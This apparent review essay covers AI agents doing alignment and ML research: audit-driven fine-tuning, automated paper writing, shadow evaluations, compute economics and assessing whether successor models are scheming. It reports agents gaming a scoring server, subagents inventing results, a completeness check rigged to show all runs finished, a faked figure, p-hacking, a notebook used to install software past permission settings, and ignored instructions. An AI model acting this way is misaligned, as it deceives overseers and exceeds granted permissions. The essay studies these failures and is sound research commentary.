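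score = (number of harms reduced / 10) × geometric mean of the gaps closed on those harms

Reducing five of the ten harms by 0.4 each scores 0.2, the same as reducing all ten by 0.2. After a week, the best accepted methods had lowered the average audit score from 6.20 to 4.92 on the first model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the second. The ten goals conflicted with helpfulness but rarely with each other. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted method scored 21.6%. Another scored 48.0%, but the team rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of that run's 73 rejections.

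The team then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets, and training on the best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version's audit score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, closed 72%.

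Sonnet 5's winning dataset had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because production training has to shape a model's general behaviour, while Sonnet 5 was working on ten measured failures. The early version had also received some training on alignment-relevant data, which may have made the remaining work easier.

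The 65% is less certain than the results on small models. It comes from the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and it is again the best of many noisy scores. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally undergo. Sonnet 5 was also not much weaker than its target, the early Opus. It scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the early Opus scored 158. The trial does show that the approach can work on a model of production size. The April method had failed on Claude Sonnet 4, though on a different problem.

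### Failures that nobody has measured

All of these agents needed a score to optimize. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark or audit, either because it is new or because it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. Very rare failures are also a problem because an ordinary test may never trigger them. Some failures may appear only after the target model has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. The team suggests training a model to predict which failures the next generation of models will have, and building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

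*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that already did part of the second task. The agent starts from a single example of bad behaviour, hypothesises what triggered it, and tries variations, writing 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each. It holds out some of the variations that differ most from the rest as a test, trains the model on the others, and adjusts the mixture of data after every attempt. The harmless requests are used to check whether the model has simply learned to refuse or contradict its users.

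On Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced sycophancy on an outside benchmark from 68.0% to 42.0% and raised a political neutrality score from 45.7% to 70.4%, with little change in general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B was harder to improve because it quickly lost other abilities during training. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, its score on a knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this by using ordinary data for 85% of the training, but the rate of sycophantic answers then fell by only slightly more than two percentage points.

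Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on sycophancy, political bias and a known type of jailbreak, so they already knew what to look for and could check two of the fixes against existing benchmarks. For a new failure, the agent's own test cases might be the only evidence that a fix had worked. A person or an auditing agent would also have to find the first example and recognise it as a failure.

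## Agents given an open research question

Chen and colleagues gave their agents a known failure, a target model and a score to raise. A system that writes research papers starts with much less, sometimes only a broad topic. It has to decide what to ask, which experiments would answer the question, and when the answer is good enough to publish.

### The AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, August 2024) described a pipeline that goes from idea to finished paper without human help. People first supply a template, a small working program such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. A language model proposes studies based on the template, writes a plan for each and rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility. It also searches a database of published papers and drops ideas too close to existing work.

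A coding assistant then edits the template and runs the experiment. If the program crashes, the assistant reads the error and can retry up to four times. After each experiment, it writes lab notes and plans the next one, for up to five rounds. Finally, it fills in a blank conference paper section by section and searches for references. Each paper cost less than $15.

The last step is an automated review based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The team judged its system's papers mainly by these reviews, so their accuracy matters. A later version of the work, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested the reviewer on conference papers from 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those that the conference had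 accepted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was therefore

[(1 − 0.52) + (1 − 0.17)] / 2 ≈ 0.66.

Human reviewers also scored 0.66 in an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, but they made the opposite errors, wrongly accepting 17% and wrongly rejecting 52%. The automated reviewer is therefore a poor filter for a system that can write hundreds of papers a week. The 2026 article also reports that newer models write better papers, but this finding relies on the same reviewer.

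*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a template. The system writes its own first program and then explores variations as a branching tree, where each node is one program with its results. After a program runs, a model that can read images checks its plots, and the system marks the node as buggy if the code crashed or a plot is misleading. It then repairs buggy nodes or refines the most promising working ones, several at a time.

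A manager agent takes this search through four stages: building a working prototype, tuning settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which change or remove one part of the method at a time to see whether it matters. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. So even when its code runs perfectly, the system needs some research judgment to recognise which results are worth pursuing.

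### One acceptance out of three

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. Two of the three papers scored too low to be accepted. The third received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance.

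The accepted paper tested whether penalizing large changes between successive steps of a network's processing would help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty did not help. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which could undermine the result. They also found a misinterpreted figure. The workshop's reviewers had asked for a clearer motivation, other network designs and more varied tasks, none of which would have exposed the overlap.

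The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, so the bar was fairly low. Even a system whose papers each had only a 20% chance of acceptance would get at least one of three accepted with a probability of

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

One success in three attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the success rate. The three papers were also not typical of the system's output, because the team chose three ideas out of about forty, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could pass peer review at all, not how often. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise says that published work on this kind of system mostly establishes feasibility rather than quality.

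### A pipeline on a safety question

A similar pipeline completed a safety study in 2025. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro to develop and evaluate ideas, and Claude Code to run the experiments and write the papers. Of the four ideas they tried, only the one on detecting jailbreaks became a paper. The other three, which concerned reinforcement learning or models that predict how an environment will change, failed.

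The pipeline tested whether semantic entropy, a measure that is high when a model's answers to the same prompt differ a lot in meaning, could detect jailbreaks. Researchers already used the measure to detect made-up facts. The result was negative, and the paper warned that stronger alignment can break this kind of detector. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. The human reviewer found the work technically sound but noted that it mostly used simple baselines and offered no alternative.

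People still made several important decisions. They chose the ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers the ideas were based on, and they noticed degenerate output in the jailbreak experiment that the evaluating agent had missed. They also edited the text with Claude Code, partly to tone down its claims. The conference's checklist still lists the design, execution and writing as at least 95% AI work, but that figure measures the amount of labour, so a few decisive corrections count for little in it.

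The failed attempts show what could go wrong without such corrections. In one, the agent was supposed to combine an existing model of an environment with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps, so the agent replaced the planner with a simpler standard method and no longer tested the original idea. At another point, the agents went on to test a hypothesis although their baseline performed 95% below its published level. Trehan and Chopra ran each idea only once or twice and kept no systematic count of errors, so they cannot say how common these failures are.

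### The personas question

In mid-2026, Kirgis and colleagues used two unpublished papers to test whether an agent could answer a question that somebody else needed answered, which a workshop review cannot show. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the papers' authors, who have spent months on the same problem, grade the result as if they were reviewing for NeurIPS.

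One of the two questions, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personas can be broken down into traits, measured and controlled by changing its weights (the numbers it learns in training). Personas are stable patterns of behaviour, and they can affect whether a model cheats in training or takes unauthorised actions.

The agent's basic method was to fine-tune a model towards one trait and record the change in its weights:

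d(formal) = weights after training on formal text − original weights

In the simplest case, adding several such changes combines the traits:

new weights = original weights + a × d(formal) + b × d(cheerful)

If the two traits are independent, raising *a* makes the model more formal without making it less cheerful. The main alternative, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity but not its weights. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits can be combined, and at least one test of a behaviour it had not trained directly.

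The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of API credit, separate funds for renting GPUs, and full use of a virtual machine and the web. It could delegate work to subagents, one of which saw only the finished PDF and reviewed it like a conference referee. It could also submit drafts to three outside AI reviewing services. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable final draft.

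### How the run went

The agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. After some positive results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had aimed to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours, but dropped this claim when an early test found no effect. It then used much more computing power to repeat the negative finding on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

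The subagent scored the draft 3 out of 10 in its first review. The agent ran the stronger experiments that the subagent demanded, including a comparison with a rival steering method given the same training budget, which overturned the paper's main claim. The agent still declared the project complete, though it rated its own paper below a weak accept. With the extra day, it tried one more method in a nine-hour experiment. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped.

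David Africa, who co-wrote the original study, gave the paper 2 out of 6, a clear rejection. He rated its originality 3 out of 4, its quality and significance 2, and its clarity 1. The five main traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) seemed hand-picked. The agent had measured them mainly by counting words from a fixed list for each trait. This is close to circular, because a model trained on formal text will use formal words whether or not its behaviour has changed more deeply. Africa also wanted a comparison with the weight change from ordinary instruction training, to see which effects were specific to the traits.

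### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues found the same five failures in this run and in the other one, where the task was to develop a way to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

Both agents misjudged whether their work was good enough. They tested good hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then treated the weak results as conclusive. The most lenient of the outside review services recommended accepting early drafts. The others were much more critical, and one said a draft read like "a converted internal document", but both agents cited the lenient verdict in their final reports.

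In fifteen rounds of their own reviews, the agents never recommended acceptance, and they identified most of what the human experts later criticised. The table compares the agents' criticisms of the personas paper with the experts'.

| Africa's criticism | The agent's final self-review |
|---|---|
| The traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
| The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
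| Changing weights is no better than steering once capacity is matched | The paper makes no clear positive claim |
| The writing is dense and heavily hedged | One passage is "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |

The agent responded to the AI reviews by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, when it needed better data or a different experiment. One reason may be that the reviews mixed fatal problems with many small ones, and the agent gave them similar weight. The reviews may also be less perceptive than they look. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

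**Backtracking.** The agents reran experiments and fixed errors but never restarted a project. In the tabular-data run, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped looking for a detector and wrote a paper arguing that none could be built from the model's internals. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example", since a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail. The agents could have given a fresh subagent the question without the history of failures, but they rarely did. The task may have contributed, because it required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had no answer.

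The agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, yet one finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its work again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and underestimate how much they could do in that time.

**Following instructions over several days.** The agents had to explore for 48 hours before writing unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. They acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. Each agent had one paid credit for the best reviewing service, but only one agent used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding the nine-page limit.

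Some team members think the cause was a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into early conclusions. The second explanation fits the beginning of both runs better, because the agents' first hypotheses resembled the team's own early ideas. The agents could evidently think of good directions, but they abandoned them on poor evidence and did not find new ones as good.

### What the agents did well

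The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They solved every technical problem except the bug in OpenClaw, although most of the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the personas run, the agent also found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect. Africa considered this significant because the earlier work would have led him to expect otherwise.

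The team reviewed the code and the record of model calls and found no significant reward hacking. The agents began with claims that would have been easier to publish but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case before the final draft. In one run, an agent put an access token into the project's code repository.

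This is a better record than that of Wen's agents, which repeatedly gamed their scoring server. The personas agent may have done better because it had no exact score to exploit. The team also defined reward hacking narrowly, as results that deceive the grader into giving a high score. Some collaborators thought settling on a negative result too early was a similar shortcut, since it let the agent finish a paper without solving the problem.

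### How far the result can be trusted

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to defend. Africa said the agent's paper missed the point of his team's study, a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. This suggests he was partly comparing the paper with his own work. But his main objections, to the choice of traits and the circular measure, would apply whatever method he preferred, and the agent's own reviewer had raised them too.

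The team's expectations are another possible source of bias. In an essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself. They recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews and much of the underlying record. A reader of the essay objected that keeping track of time, deciding when to stop exploring and calling in reviewers may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The OpenClaw bug also forced resets that erased some of the agents' context, five times in the personas run and 14 times in the other, though both runs failed in much the same way.

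To test the scaffold's influence, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data question, but not the personas question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent found a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no original contribution. It also managed its resources badly, though in the opposite way from the earlier agent, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the paper. OpenClaw alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, at least on the tabular-data question.

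### Stronger models in October 2026

Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) already reports a larger test of these and newer models in the natural sciences. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what each follow-up would have to achieve. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers, none of which met every condition set for it.

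The table shows three of the strongest agents and Claude Opus 4.8, the model from the personas run.

| | Papers that passed every integrity check | Average share of integrity checks passed | Average share of research requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65% | 60% |

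The newer models did much better, and the total of zero hides this because a single missed item failed the whole paper. If a paper had 30 requirements (an invented number) and a 95% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

of the time. When the researchers required only 90% of the items that defined scientific success, GPT-6 Astra reached that level on four papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on three. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

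The integrity results seem to conflict with the clean record in the shadow evaluations. Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 papers, and the most common violation across all agents was a mismatch between the paper and its code. But this check was much broader, and a paper could fail it as easily through a careless error as through deliberate deception. Kirgis and colleagues had also told their main agent to double-check its subagents.

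Lee and colleagues then read the records of 64 runs and found insufficient backtracking in 34. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. Lenient self-checking was more common, with 58 cases. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then based its completeness check on that program's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported that 41 of 41 experiment runs had finished.

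These agents received every requirement in advance, so they did not have to guess what the scientists wanted. In about half of the projects, the agent still had to decide which experiment would answer the question. The result therefore reflects both reliability and research judgment, and a missing experiment or log file is weak evidence of whether an agent can choose a good question.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) examines that choice more directly, with agents that pick their own questions. A critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agents accepted most of them. The criticism changed how the agents measured or compared things in every run, but it never changed their question. In one case, the critic pointed out that a supposed finding was a mathematical certainty, and the agent changed the comparison but kept the question. Feedback in the personas run also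 improved the details without leading the agent to reconsider the project.

### Daily use at Goodfire

Agents have been more useful where a researcher supplies the question and looks at each result. Goodfire, an interpretability company, described several months of such work in 2025. According to its *You and Your Research Agent*, all of its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily, and it has its own agent for experiments, Scribe.

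In an early test, Goodfire's researchers gave Scribe a model trained on DNA, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find interesting features. It found one that responds to the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. They and their partners had already reported this feature in a paper, so they could tell the answer was right. In other tests, Scribe found a way to remove some unwanted memorisation from an image model and located neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi. Broad knowledge also helped. An agent recognises the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA as the signals that end a protein, while a machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in them.

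The most useful tool was a notebook, a document in which code runs in small blocks and the results appear beside it. Agents that write ordinary scripts have to reload a large model after every trivial error, and they leave behind many nearly identical files. In a notebook, the model stays loaded and the agent reruns only the faulty block. The notebook also created a security problem, because some agents found they could use it to install software when the permission settings on their normal command line prevented them from doing so.

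Three kinds of error recurred, all of which made results look better than they were:

- **Shortcutting:** an agent that could not download a dataset made a figure of the trend it expected to see.
- **P-hacking:** agents presented failures as successes, for example by calling an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal" or highlighting the one input in a hundred that worked.
- **"Eureka"-ing:** agents accepted the results of obvious bugs, such as 100% accuracy, as breakthroughs.

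Trehan and Chopra found the same overoptimism in their pipeline and traced part of it to agents that evaluated an experiment from its summary instead of the raw logs. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up promising ideas too easily, which is nearly the opposite mistake. Both errors come from misjudging what a weak result shows. Goodfire's examples come from older models, including Claude Sonnet 4, and the company did not count how often each error occurred.

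Goodfire reduced these errors by having a second agent criticise the first, during or after the experiment. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. The company also ran several agents on the same question, since one useful result could justify the cost of the other runs and agreement between agents served as a replication. After a successful experiment, agents were surprisingly good at proposing follow-ups, which people could then run in parallel.

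Agents had more trouble deciding when to abandon an idea. Goodfire attributes this partly to missing context, because researchers rely heavily on old conversations, memories of failed attempts and intuitions built up over weeks on a project. An agent that starts with only the code and a question doesn't have that background.

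## How much compute the experiments used, and whether it held them back

Running several agents on the same question, as Goodfire does, makes sense only if each run is cheap. So far most have been.

| Work | Model doing the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Describing features by a fixed procedure (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 per feature |
| Describing neurons by a fixed procedure (Choi and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini | $0.046 per neuron |
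| InterpAgent's explanation loop (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | GPT-4o mini | $0.006 per feature |
| Agent that steers and tests features (Parkhamchuk and Payne) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39–1.70 per feature |
| MAIA on vision models (Oikarinen and colleagues) | GPT-4o | $0.65–1.16 per neuron |
| Labelling circuits without an agent (Patel and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini | $0.05–0.60 per circuit |
| Weak-to-strong training, April 2026 (Wen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | $22 per agent-hour, about $18,000 in all |
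| Training away failures, August 2026 (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | about $4 per agent-hour, without GPUs |
| Shadow evaluations, mid-2026 (Kirgis and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,000–1,250 per paper, without GPUs |

The April figure of $22 includes GPU time and the August figure of $4 covers only model fees, so the difference between them is not a fall in price. In a full August run, five agents worked for up to 48 hours each, or 240 agent-hours in total. At $4 per agent-hour, the fees came to at most $960 for about 150 scored methods, or $6.40 per method. A human researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea cost $1,200. Neither the agents' cost nor the human's includes training the target model.

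In interpretability, the price per item matters more because there are so many items. Running Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent on the 458,752 neurons that Choi and colleagues covered for about $21,000 would have cost between $179,000 and $780,000. Compute would limit anyone who wanted an agent to investigate every unit in a model. But the agent scored no better than a fixed procedure, so there is little reason yet to pay for that. An agent is easier to justify for the few units someone has a reason to care about.

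The shadow evaluations are the clearest case where compute was not the limit. One Opus 4.8 agent used just over a third of its $3,000 budget for model calls and the other used about 40%, along with hundreds of GPU-hours. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the original human studies took much longer and used far more GPU time, but they doubt that a larger budget would have changed the verdict, because the reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments rather than the number. The original researchers had also helped set the budgets, and each agent had to answer only one question from a longer paper.

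GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of money when it repeated one of the two projects, because it spent most of its budget going through hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate solution only when little was left. More money might have helped that run, but planning how to spend the budget would have helped too.

Extra compute for reasoning did improve the work. In pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and handed in barely readable papers within a few days. With reasoning at a high setting, they read more and wrote better, though they made the same basic mistakes. At the highest setting, they often timed out.

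### Cheap because the experiments were short

The two Anthropic studies used little compute, partly because the researchers chose small models and short training runs. Runs took under two hours in the April study and about half an hour in the August study, so an agent could try an idea, see the score and try another several times a day.

Suppose each trial took three days instead:

150 trials × 0.5 hours = 75 GPU-hours

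150 trials × 72 hours = 10,800 GPU-hours

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the bill rises from $225 for the short trials to $32,400 for the long ones, which a large AI company can easily afford. The delay is harder to avoid. With five GPUs, one for each agent, the full set takes 15 hours if the trials are short and 90 days if they are long. A company could rent 150 GPUs and finish the long trials in three days, but then the agents could not use the results of one trial to plan another. Thirty rounds of five long trials, each building on the last, take 90 days however many GPUs are available. These figures assume that each trial needs only one GPU, but a large target model would need more.

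Chen and colleagues worry that compute could slow alignment research, because some failures appear only after days of work and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Alignment research would continue, but it could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Nobody has measured this effect yet. When the team moved to a production-size model, though, it had to keep each attempt fast and cheap, so it let Claude Sonnet 5 change only the training data.

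Their proposed remedy is to train a model to forecast whether an idea will work before anyone runs the experiment. Say that 15 of 150 ideas would work, and that the forecaster approves 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. (These numbers are invented.) It would approve 12 good ideas and 27 bad ones, and testing them would take

39 × 72 = 2,808 GPU-hours,

about a quarter of the original total, at the price of three missed ideas. Chen and colleagues also want agents to get better at deciding what to try first, when to stop an experiment early, and which quick measurements predict the result of a slow one.

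These are all forms of research judgment, so the proposal amounts to replacing compute with judgment. Some evidence suggests that this kind of judgment is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But a forecaster has to learn from past results, and the slow experiments where it would be most useful have the fewest past results.

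### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists have a general version of this problem. If AI agents multiply the labour available for research while the compute for experiments stays fixed, how much faster does research go? They often use this formula:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, and L is labour from people or agents. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The important number is r, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. If r is close to 1, either input can largely replace the other, but if r is well below zero, each is nearly useless without the other.

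With a = 0.5, r = −1 and K = 1, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

One unit of labour (L) gives an output (Y) of 1, and ten units give 1.8. As L grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches 0 and Y approaches 1/0.5 = 2. A laboratory with unlimited free researchers and no new chips would at most double its output.

Other values of r give very different answers. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), so the table lists both.

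| r | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

At r = 0 the formula turns into K^a × L^(1−a), known as the Cobb–Douglas function.

Agents need chips to run, so a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between running agents and running the experiments those agents propose.

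### Conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the firms responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two inputs must be easy to exchange. The estimate is the slope in

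ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The result was 2.58, close to the last row of the table. On this reading, agents with good ideas could make up for scarce chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale.

The compute needed for a convincing experiment in 2016 would hardly be enough for one in 2024, because the models had grown so much. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which K is the number of experiments a firm can run on models close in size to its best ones. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

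Both results rest on 27 yearly observations and much guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, a press report of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every firm in every year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The definitions probably differ, but it is hard to rely heavily on a σ that depends on such an uncertain ratio.

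Newer work has not settled the matter. In the 2026 paper, Whitfill, Wu and seven coauthors call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive and instead estimate the whole feedback loop. They calculate that AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure since coding agents arrived is roughly 9%, though rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

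Others borrow estimates from other fields or guess. Forethought's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch, which knew of no good estimate for AI research and pointed to American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. That value would put AI research in the second row of the table, but manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

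Several people have guessed how much faster researchers would have to work, with compute unchanged, for AI progress as a whole to double in speed. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, uses a rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling the pace then takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates around 5 times, and interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8. It interprets Anthropic's own estimate as about 40, which it considers far too high. If the relationship is Cobb–Douglas, these three estimates, which draw on much the same evidence, correspond to exponents on labour of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19.

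*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a more informative approach, an experiment that randomises compute budgets so that differences in output could be traced to compute alone. Agents suit this design because a laboratory can give many copies the same question with different budgets, which it could hardly do with its staff.

All of these estimates concern research on making AI more capable. For safety research, how much compute matters probably depends on whether a small model is enough. As long as agents can develop methods on models with a few billion parameters, the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model seems to fit better, and compute is a minor concern. The second version becomes more relevant once a result has to hold on a production model. Wen and colleagues tried the April method on Claude Sonnet 4 and found no measurable gain, so good results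 on small models cannot always replace an expensive test on a production model.

### What the laboratories said in autumn 2026

The large AI companies now have more agent labour than anyone else, so they should be the first to notice if compute is holding it back. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

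A share of the work is not a speed. If the 26% had taken 26% of the time and Claude now finished it instantly, while everything else went at the old pace, research would be

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead. Anthropic's risk report from August, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

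Kwa reached a similar figure with a different method. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else has sped up, a Cobb–Douglas calculation makes each researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. Applying Greenblatt's rule to that gives an overall speed-up of 1.77. Kwa warns that the new code may be wordier or less useful than the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusions. Programmers' own impressions are an even less reliable measure of speed-up than lines of code. In a METR study from early 2025, AI made programmers about 20% slower, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

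Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The new model scored above the earlier trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment, according to the news site Decrypt. That is consistent with compute being the scarcer input, but a company's explanation of its own success is weak evidence.

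In an interview published a month later, on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. This differs in emphasis from the earlier statement, but both can be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a great deal to progress without changing its pace.

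## Checking research results that no test can score

Extra compute lets agents run more experiments, but somebody still has to judge what the results imply about a model's safety. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that this judgement could be badly wrong even if every agent is trying to help. They examine a plan, proposed by several researchers, in which each generation of agents helps align the next, starting with today's.

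Each round of the plan ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues worry that this assessment could look convincing, pass review and still be wrong. They set aside cases where the plan fails because an agent that is already scheming sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the new agent.

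### The argument

Researchers cannot safely test directly whether a very capable system is aligned, because that would mean giving it a real opportunity to cause serious harm and seeing what it does. They rely instead on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on models with planted flaws, and measurements of a model's internal activity.

Somebody has to decide how much evidence a good result on a proxy provides about the real system, and how to combine many such results into one probability. Bowkis and colleagues class both as hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, along with deciding which lines of research deserve resources. In the early stages, people would make most of these decisions while agents did work that looks easy to check. But an agent that audits a model already decides which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results. Pfau, one of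 those colleagues, argues in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that such decisions run through all of an agent's work, including what it plots and which patterns it mentions, so a supervisor can't pick them out and check them separately.

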